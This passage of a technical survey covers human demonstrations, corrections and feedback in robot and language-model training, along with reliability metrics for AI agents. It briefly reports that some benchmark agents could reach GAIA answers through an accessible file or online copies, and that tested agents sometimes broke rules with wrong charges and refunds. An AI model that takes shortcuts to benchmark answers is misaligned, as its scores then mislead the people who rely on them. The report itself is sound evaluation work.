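# Human-augmented AI: how human demonstrations, feedback and live help are built into AI systems, and whether they make them reliable in the real world

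## What human-augmented AI means and how reliability is measured

Human-augmented AI is artificial intelligence that uses people's demonstrations, feedback or live help while it learns or while it works. People help train language models by comparing the models' answers, and help train robots by steering the robots' arms through a task. Some driverless cars can get help from remote staff. The term "human-augmented AI" has no settled technical definition, and most of the research uses the older names human-in-the-loop learning, interactive learning and learning from human feedback.

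Those names overlap. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) uses that phrase as an umbrella term and divides the field by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system stays in control and selects examples for a person to label. In interactive machine learning, people and the system share control, and in machine teaching, a human expert directs the training. "Learning from human feedback" usually means training on people's judgements of a model's outputs. Robotics has its own terms, which the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2022) found neither clear nor unified. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* has since added another.

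Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies and commentators use "human in the loop" to suggest safety without explaining what the person does. They want readers to ask whether the person contributes during training or during live decisions and, if during decisions, what evidence shows an effect. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish systems mainly by who decides. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the software decides, such as a video recommender that chooses the videos and takes corrections from people. They use "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides, such as a physician who may get a software warning about giving steroids to a diabetic patient but still writes the prescription.

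### Where people come in: a robot that folds laundry

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with two arms and three cameras that folds clothes, controlled by a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model is a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words, and it returns movement commands for the arms and grippers. Training is the process of adjusting the several billion numbers that make up the policy.

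Training starts with demonstrations, in which an operator steers the robot's arms through a task by remote control while the system records the camera images and the operator's actions at each moment. Physical Intelligence started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot, and then added demonstrations of the folding task. The simplest way to use these recordings is supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. For each recorded moment, the training program compares the policy's action with the operator's and adjusts the policy's numbers to make the operator's action more likely. Supervised learning from demonstrations is usually called behaviour cloning.

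Next the robot folds on its own while an expert watches some of the attempts. If a fold is going wrong, the expert takes over and corrects it, and the recording of the correction becomes training data. These corrections cover situations that demonstrations tend to miss, since a skilled operator rarely tangles a sleeve the way a half-trained robot does. Amin and colleagues do not expect corrections to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task, even experts vary in how well they do it, and a takeover does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

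People also label each finished attempt a success or a failure, which makes reinforcement learning possible. The policy tries the task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to better scores more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate the right action. In the laundry scheme, every time step subtracts one point and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so a quick fold scores higher than a slow one, and both score higher than a failure. Written answers don't clearly succeed or fail in this way, so developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.

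Human input can continue after a system is sold. Weave Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sells a home laundry robot called Isaac 0 for $7,999. When the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it cannot fix, a Weave specialist takes over remotely for 5 to 10 seconds and then hands control back, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Electronics360 adds that Weave uses data from these interventions for training, so they serve as feedback as well as help on request. An intervention can therefore fix the immediate problem and improve the robot's later performance, but measuring one of these benefits does not measure the other.

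All of this input comes from particular clothes, rooms and operators. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a policy that practised on T-shirts in a bright workshop may face a sequinned dress in a dim bedroom. *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence* (Miao and Liu, 2022) gives an example from wildlife cameras in a national park in Mozambique. As animals migrate and recolonise, the cameras photograph new species, and a model has no correct label for a species that was absent from its training. The system sent pictures to people whenever the model's confidence was low, which caught 82.6% of the new-species cases. In the rest, about one in six, the model gave the animal a wrong name with high confidence.

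A scheme like that depends on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model labels pictures with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are right. Without calibration, a model's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases are doubtful enough to pass to a person (deferral).

### Four dimensions of reliability

The usual measure of an AI system is accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that accuracy leaves out most of what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making mean by reliability. They study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. They split reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics in total.

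| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task turn out the same way each time? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Tool failures; changed data formats and interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures); Brier score, which combines the two |
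| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how bad are the results? | Compliance; severity of harm |

The outcome metric measures consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the final score averages this over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, as do five failures, while four successes out of five give 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an equally accurate agent that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second may fail on any task.

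Small failure rates compound over long jobs. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed on roughly 99% of single attempts. This calculation doesn't hold when failures are concentrated in one kind of task. If one laundry item in ten is a fitted sheet, a robot that folds every shirt and ruins every fitted sheet also scores 90%, but it will fold ten shirts in a row every time, and a person can take the sheets out beforehand.

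Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench is a customer service simulation, from which they used 26 airline tasks and excluded the other 24 because an earlier check had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, wrote five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2 and altered the data formats. They asked the agent how confident it was after each task, and used a language model to judge rule violations.

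Accuracy climbed steadily over those 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

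Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard, still listed 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and on GAIA both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The finding does not cover the stronger models released since. The dashboard also lists corrections to the preprint. The preprint's outcome metric had scored every task without a unanimous result as zero, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. On GAIA, some agents had been able to get the answers from a file in a directory they could open or from copies online. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore out of date.

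Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. Comparing the slopes of the two is only suggestive, because they use different scales and the researchers designed the reliability metrics so that a gain in accuracy would not automatically raise them. The least accurate agent, for example, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen, largely because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. There is stronger evidence that agents which solve far more tasks than their predecessors still give different results when they attempt the same task more than once.

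Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also address the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. In *New Paper*, a plain-language essay on the preprint, they argue that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before that happened, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for it. They forecast that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line projection from their data, which they concede would reach perfect reliability in three years.

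### What would show that human input helps

No person helped the agents in these tests, so the Princeton study supplies a way to measure reliability and no evidence about human input. Its tasks are also fixed, and a user's tasks are not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, starts from the definition in traditional software engineering: the probability of providing the required service without failure, in future use, under stated conditions. That probability depends on the operational profile, which lists the demands a particular user makes and how often each occurs. In the simplest case,

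probability of failure = Σ (how often demand *x* occurs) × (probability of failure on *x*).

Suppose a robot fails on 20% of button-up shirts and 2% of everything else. In a laundromat where button-ups make up 5% of the load, it fails on 2.9% of items. Where they make up half the load, it fails on 11% with the same policy.

Zhao's definition is narrower than that of Rabanser and colleagues because it treats safety as a separate property. For human input, that difference matters less than Zhao's point that the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The same is true of human corrections,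 so helping a robot out of a hundred rare tangles may do less for a laundromat than one fix to the way the robot picks up a collar.

Evidence that human input improves reliability in use therefore has to meet three conditions. It must compare the system with and without that input, keeping everything else the same. The comparison must take place where people use the system, or on cases shown to match that use. The test cases must also not appear in the training data, because otherwise the result may reflect only memorization.

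The laundry robots show how rarely one result meets all three. Amin and colleagues compared their final model with a version trained without data from the robot's own practice. On button-up shirts, the hard garment they chose for measurement, the practice data more than doubled the number of successful folds per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But the practice data combined solo attempts, success labels and expert corrections, and in a separate experiment with T-shirts and shorts, the folding rate rose by 50% without any corrections. The gain on button-ups therefore cannot simply be credited to the experts who took over. The same robot folded unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. That run tested new cases in the right setting, but it had no comparison.

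Physical Intelligence (2026) published Weave's comparison of two versions of a folding model in a working San Francisco laundromat. The version whose early, general training included Weave's own data had 42% fewer runs of repeated missed grasps per load and needed 50% fewer interventions by remote specialists. This is comparative evidence from the field, though it comes from a business partner of the model's maker. Weave does not report how many loads it counted, whether the garments were new to the model, or how much of its data came from people steering the robot.

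The fall in interventions in Weave's second figure means the model has improved, but the laundry may not have. Customers receive the combined work of the model and the specialists, so if the specialists already corrected every bad fold, a better model reduces the labour per load without making the laundry neater. A company can also deliver better laundry with an unchanged model by hiring more specialists. A test of the model therefore counts successes without help, while a test of the system counts finished results with help, along with the human time, the delays and the helpers' own mistakes. Ultra, a warehouse-robot company that uses the same family of models, reports a full shift of order packing at 96.4% autonomy, with people stepping in when the model has trouble, so its customers' orders depend on both. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that an agent that succeeds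 on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

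## Training on human demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning from demonstrations. Developers use it to train driving software, robot arms and language models. For language models, the demonstrations are answers people have written, and the method is called supervised fine-tuning. Demonstrations cover only the situations that people got into, so they may not show a system how to handle the situations its own mistakes create.

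### From recordings to a policy

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) studied a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. Its task was to put a green felt ball in a basket and leave two red balls alone. To record a demonstration, an operator moved a second arm by hand and the robot arm copied the movement. Thirty times a second, the computer stored the images from two cameras, the positions of the robot's six joints and the positions the operator commanded. A demonstration lasted 17 seconds on average, so 200 of them gave about 103,000 examples, each pairing an observation with the operator's action.

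Training works through these pairs in small random batches. For each pair, the policy computes how probable the human's action is, given the observation, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Over all pairs,

loss = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where *s* is the observation, *a* is the human's action and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to that action. An action that the policy rates at 99% adds 0.01 to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 1% adds 4.6. After each batch, the training program changes the policy's numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

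Joint positions vary continuously, so robot policies often minimise a substitute loss, such as the squared distance between predicted and recorded positions. This is equivalent to the original loss if human actions scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising squared distance fails when people do a task in two different ways. If half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the best prediction by this measure averages the two paths and steers the robot into the obstacle. Diffusion Policy, a widely used method, can avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them into one of the possible movements.

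The trained policy runs in a loop. It returns a command, the arm moves, and the cameras supply new images for the next command. Many robot policies return a chunk of commands at once. ACT, one of the four policies that Cowling tested, returns 100 commands, which the arm follows for about three seconds before the policy uses a new image. The loss doesn't measure whether the ball reaches the basket, so the ball gets there only if the policy's movements are close enough to the operator's.

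### The same procedure in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The observation is the user's request plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the loss is the formula above. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. An expert writes a polite reply, and training makes each of its tokens more probable given the request and the tokens before it.

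The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They called this step training a "supervised policy", a term roboticists also use, and then trained the model on people's preferences.

Training a language model on demonstrations differs from training the robot arm in two practical ways. The language model has already trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, according to Zeng and colleagues), so the demonstrations adjust a model that can already write. And once the model chooses a token, the token joins the text, whereas the result of a command to a gripper also depends on the motors, friction and whether the ball rolls away.

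### Why small errors compound

Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action on a share *e* of steps, and a task takes *T* steps. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the policy somewhere no demonstrator went, and it loses every step from then on. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t*−1), because all the steps before it have to be right. The error then costs that step and all the later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. The expected number of lost steps is therefore

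Σ *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t*−1) × (*T* − *t* + 1), for *t* from 1 to *T*.

If the policy can get back on track at once, each error loses one step and the expected loss is only *eT*. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, a policy that cannot recover loses 4.9 steps on average and one that can loses 0.1. About 90% of attempts contain no error, and without recovery the rest lose about 51 steps each. If the task doubles to 200 steps, the average loss without recovery rises almost fourfold, to 18.8 steps, while the loss with recovery rises only to 0.2.

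As long as *eT* is small, the sum is close to *eT*²/2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same reasoning to explain why the loss grows with the square of the task's length. The general worst case is twice as bad. If all the errors fall on the first step, an average error rate of *e* means an *eT* chance of losing all *T* steps, which is an expected loss of *eT*² steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from imitation can grow this fast.

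*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *ueT*. Here *T* is the number of steps, *e* is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. However, behaviour cloning lowers the error rate only in the situations the demonstrators reached. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by having the expert label the situations the policy reaches.

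### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that this analysis makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. The older argument takes the error rate per step as given and asks what it costs. Foster and colleagues start from the number of demonstrations and ask how likely the trained policy is to depart from the expert anywhere in a whole attempt. With the logarithmic loss, and under certain assumptions, that chance does not grow with the length of the task. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy's expected shortfall in reward is at most

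8*R* × log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* the largest total reward an attempt can earn, |Π| the number of different policies the model could represent and δ the chance that the bound fails. *T* does not appear.

The worked case shows how both results can be right. At 100 steps, the chance of at least one error was 9.5%. If that chance stays the same at 200 steps, the error rate per step must have halved. The expected loss is then 9.7 steps, still 4.9% of the task, instead of 18.8 steps.

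The assumptions behind the formula are demanding:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of |Π| grows with *T*.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is, as it does when an attempt simply succeeds or fails. If every step earns a reward, *R* grows with *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* (though no longer to its square).

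Learning is also slower when the expert varies their actions, because the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with *T*².

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the imitator and the expert did not widen on longer tasks. The experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, so the assumption that the model can represent the expert's policy held by design. The gap did widen in a text task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complex policy. A human operator, who sees the table from other angles and remembers what just happened, may well do things that a policy with two small cameras cannot represent, and then the gap can again grow with task length.

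A language model can choose exactly the token the expert chose, but a robot can never reproduce an expert's joint angles exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting errors can compound much faster than quadratically, even when the expert acts smoothly and consistently and small disturbances to the system die out by themselves. For some of these systems, any smooth and consistent policy trained only on demonstrations makes errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This is because the same demonstrations can fit two different systems, and a reaction that steadies one destabilises the other. In a simulation designed to be hard in this way, random commands ended up doing less damage than any of the learned policies.

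The proof does not apply to policies that return chunks of actions, and may not apply to policies that choose at random among several movements, as Diffusion Policy does. Both features reduced the error in the simulation. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also avoid exponential compounding of errors. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from watching the expert is guaranteed to work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the result that a better learning procedure cannot remove exponential compounding, and studies chunking and more exploratory demonstrations instead.

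### Thirty million examples of driving

These are mostly worst-case results, so they do not show how badly errors compound in a given task. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), an early test in driving by the driverless-car company Waymo, trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, or roughly 30 million examples. The network took in a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights, nearby vehicles and intended route, and returned the car's path for the next two seconds. In simulation, plain imitation handled stop signs, red lights and lane-following. But in 20 test scenarios where a parked car blocked part of a narrow street, it got past in 20%, collided in 50% and got stuck in 30%.

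Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, and the recordings contained no collisions, so Bansal and colleagues created synthetic examples of mistakes. They shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They also added penalties for overlapping another vehicle or leaving the road, and on a random half of the examples they switched imitation off so that only the penalties and similar terms counted. In 20 scenarios that started with the car out of position, a model trained by plain imitation never recovered. Adding the synthetic mistakes alone raised recovery to 50%, and the final model recovered every time. The final model also passed a parked car in 90% of scenarios. The improvement was smaller behind a slow car, where the model sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of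 the road.

The plain imitator predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final model did on 10,000 recorded examples of ordinary driving, but it drove far worse. A low loss on human data is therefore weak evidence of reliability, because the test doesn't measure how the policy handles situations created by its own mistakes. The plain imitator could also score well for the wrong reason. Its inputs included the car's recent motion, so it could learn to brake at a stop sign only when that motion showed that the expert was already braking. When the network drives, no expert starts braking, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues countered this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

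The final model also drove a real car. Bansal and colleagues report that it behaved as it had in simulation, but they give only videos and no failure rate. They expected merging and other highly interactive situations to need reinforcement learning, which Waymo later combined with imitation.

### More demonstrations of one scene

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations of the ball task and scored 1,340 attempts on the physical arm. An attempt succeeded if the ball was in the basket within 30 seconds. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task almost from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, had already been trained on data from other robots.

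| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, by number of demonstrations. Each figure rests on 40 attempts, or 20 to 50 for Diffusion Policy.*

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 was far ahead of the other policies. Cowling attributes this to π0.5's earlier training, although SmolVLA had also trained on other robots' data and had no such lead. With 100 or 200, ACT scored higher than π0.5, but by a margin too small to be sure of. With 12 demonstrations, ACT's gripper usually closed beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 or more, neither failure was common. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in nearly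 every attempt, and its remaining failures were mostly in the grasp.

The flat stretches in the table do not prove that more demonstrations stopped helping, because Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data. π0.5 therefore went through each recorded moment about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. The results also depended heavily on the training settings. When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 by adjusting only 0.07% of the model's weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, compared with 130 of 200 for the version in the table.

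Some of the failures came from the operator's habit of pausing, typically for 2.8 seconds, before moving at the start of a demonstration. Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pause out of the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150, and the table gives the results of this version. SmolVLA, which trained on the uncut recordings, froze in 94 of 200 attempts, which explains the dip in its success after 50 demonstrations. ACT and π0.5 trained on the same pauses but never froze, and Cowling cannot fully explain the difference.

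The trained policies were also inconsistent. When Cowling ran the same model twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls, the outcome differed in a third of cases (40 of 120). One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the robot has mastered an arrangement.

### Demonstrations of new rooms and objects

All of Cowling's tests used the same table and kinds of ball as the demonstrations, with the balls in positions the demonstrations had covered. The main change was dimmer light. A robot for sale has to work in rooms its makers have never seen, and *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examines what training data that requires. The researchers used hand-held grippers to collect more than 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations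 separately, then scored more than 15,000 attempts by real robots, all involving rooms or objects that were not in the training data.

Performance kept improving with more rooms and objects. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of rooms or objects cut the gap by about the same proportion. New objects were easier to handle than new rooms. More demonstrations in the same places helped until there were about 50 for each pair of a room and an object, or about 400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. More rooms improved the results even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

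The researchers then tried this method on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. In one afternoon, four people recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different object in each place. In eight new places with new objects, the policies for the four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts. This is stronger evidence than most laboratory results because it compares different amounts of human input on new cases in real rooms. However, the researchers set up the trials, and nobody depended on the outcome. Each rate is based on 40 attempts, five per place, which is too few to show whether the failures cluster in particular rooms.

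Going from about 90% to very high reliability this way seems to require far more rooms and objects. For the mouse task, the power law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 room-object pairs, 37 times as many as the researchers used, but they have not tested this prediction. The policy also drew on variety from outside the 32 places, because its image-processing network had already trained on a large collection of pictures. Without that earlier training, the water-pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

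### What demonstrations cannot teach

Even unlimited demonstrations may not include the best way to do a task. The training loss is lowest when the policy does exactly what the demonstrator does, well or badly. Foster and colleagues therefore measure success as closeness to the expert, without assuming that the expert is good. Cowling's policies kept the operator's pace, with successful attempts by ACT taking a median of 16.5 seconds against an average of 17 for the demonstrations. A policy can beat an individual demonstrator by averaging out slips. If ten operators each fumble at different moments, the most common action at every moment may contain no fumble. But if all ten grasp the ball in the same clumsy way, the recordings don't show a better one, and finding it takes some other signal, such as a score for speed.

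A policy also learns little from demonstrations about recovering from mistakes, as with the laundry robot's tangled sleeves. In Cowling's trials, ACT succeeded in 77% of attempts when its first grasp landed on the ball and in 17% when it missed. The figures for π0.5 were 76% and 22%. Part of the difference is because the versions trained on the least data missed most often and were also worse at everything else. Demonstrators can make mistakes on purpose and record how they fix them, or engineers can create synthetic ones, as Waymo did, but both have to guess which mistakes the policy will make.

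Demonstrations also don't teach a model which questions it cannot answer. A contractor who writes an answer knows the facts in it or has looked them up, but training makes a confident answer more probable whether or not the model has learned those facts. The contractor could write "I don't know" for some questions, but would need to know which ones the model cannot answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that compounding errors make this worse. During training, the model always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own. The paper argues that once small errors make that text drift away from anything in the training data, the model inevitably starts to make things up. Foster and colleagues' result suggests that this drift need not get worse as answers get longer, at least when their assumptions hold.

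Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT still invented facts and overlooked false premises in questions, even after further training on preferences. The robot arm has a similar fault. When ACT was trained on only 12 demonstrations, the arm started moving in all 60 attempts, but in 47 of them the gripper closed without catching the ball.

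## Human corrections while the model acts

A person watching the robot arm close its gripper beside the ball could have taken over and shown it the right next movement. Most methods for collecting such corrections build on DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell.

### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues start with a policy trained on demonstrations and then repeat four steps:

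1. Run the current policy and record every situation it reaches.
2. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
3. Add these pairs to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, DAgger keeps the policy that does best in validation tests. Early policies can spend much of an attempt stuck in one place and fill the data with near-identical situations, so DAgger lets the expert take some of the actions in the first rounds.

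In a kart-racing game, a person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 moments per lap. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it labelled 5,000 moments a round for 20 rounds. The plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added the moments when it was stuck to the data, and later policies got free.

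DAgger is designed to lower *e* in the bound *ueT*, where *e* is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Every round tests the current policy on those situations. A learner has "no regret" if its policies, averaged over the rounds, do almost as well on these tests as the best single policy chosen afterwards with all the data. If the learner has no regret and that best policy has a low error rate, the policies' average error rate is also low, and at least one policy must be as good as the average. For that policy, *e* is low and the loss grows in proportion to *T*.

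With *e* = 0.001 and an expert who can limit the damage from any mistake to five steps (*u* = 5), the bound is 0.5 lost steps in a task of 100 steps and 1 in a task of 200. The policy that could not recover lost 4.9 and 18.8. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The expert must be able to repair mistakes quickly, or *u* can grow with *T* and make the bound quadratic again.
- The model must be able to match the expert closely in all the collected situations, including the odd ones that bad policies reach.
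- The learner must have no regret. The proof covers losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally lack.
- The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to *uT*.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

A planning program can label 100,000 moments without tiring, but people are bad at labeling. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a driver who only names the right steering angle while the policy drives never feels the car respond. If control switches randomly between driver and policy, the steering seems to lag and drivers over-correct. Pilots who over-correct in this way can make an aircraft oscillate. A half-trained policy also controls a real car for much of the time.

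Their alternative is human-gated DAgger. The policy drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the moments when the expert is driving are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on the task of driving around parked cars on a two-lane road. They trained a first policy on 10,000 labelled moments of human driving, then gave each method about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control most of the time. They also trained policies on a real car, with a simulated road and obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre of driving per policy, behaviour cloning left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided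 once, and human-gated DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues say the vehicle results are too few to do more than justify further tests.

### Four readings of one takeover

Human-gated DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own. Later methods use some of that data, and they differ in their assumptions about what a takeover means. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps to insert a plug. It approaches correctly for 40 steps and then drifts to the left. The operator notices after 20 steps of drift, takes over for 20 steps to move the plug back in front of the socket, and then lets the robot finish.

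| Steps | What happens | Human-gated DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | Sirius | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Correct approach | Discard | Good enough | Copy, weight 0.77 | Estimate value |
| 41–45 | Drift begins | Discard | Good enough | Copy, weight 0.77 | Estimate value |
| 46–60 | Drift continues | Discard | Bad | Weight 0 | Estimate value |
| 61–80 | Operator steers back | Copy | Copy | Copy, weight 2.5 | Estimate value and set the constraint |
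| 81–100 | Robot inserts the plug | Discard | Good enough | Copy, weight 0.77 | Estimate value |

*How four methods would use the same attempt. For Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius, the 15 steps before a takeover count as bad.*

From this attempt, human-gated DAgger learns to move right when the plug is too far left, but nothing in the new data discourages the drift itself. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be a problem by constructing a case in which a policy copies every recovery perfectly, and so has no training loss, but keeps returning to the same bad situation and needs rescuing every time.

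Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the operator's decision not to act. It learns a cost *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Training pushes the costs towards three conditions, where *B* is a fixed threshold:

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* for the robot's actions while the operator is content to watch.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* for its actions just before a takeover.
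- During a takeover, the operator's action costs less than any other action in that situation.

The plug robot therefore learns to approach straight, to avoid drifting, and to correct its course when it does drift. Any action that avoids a takeover is good enough, so the robot does not need to copy the operator's exact path.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version, reports a test with a one-tenth-scale car on a sharp right turn. With the paper's method, the car learned to take the corner without collisions after 1,120 moments of driving, of which 311, about one minute, were under expert control. Behaviour cloning had not learned to do this after 1,680 moments. Human-gated DAgger needed only 223 expert moments, but its final policy weaved, with about 60% more jerky steering than the paper's method, because it had trained mostly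 on sudden recoveries.

The one-minute figure comes from a simple learning problem. The car chose among 64 ready-made manoeuvres, and engineers had already specified what to measure about each one, including its distance from obstacles and whether it left the permitted area. The human input only had to determine how much weight to give each of a handful of measurements. A policy that learns from raw camera images has far more to learn.

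### Takeovers as weights

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keep behaviour cloning but change how much each moment counts. In their system, Sirius, the loss is

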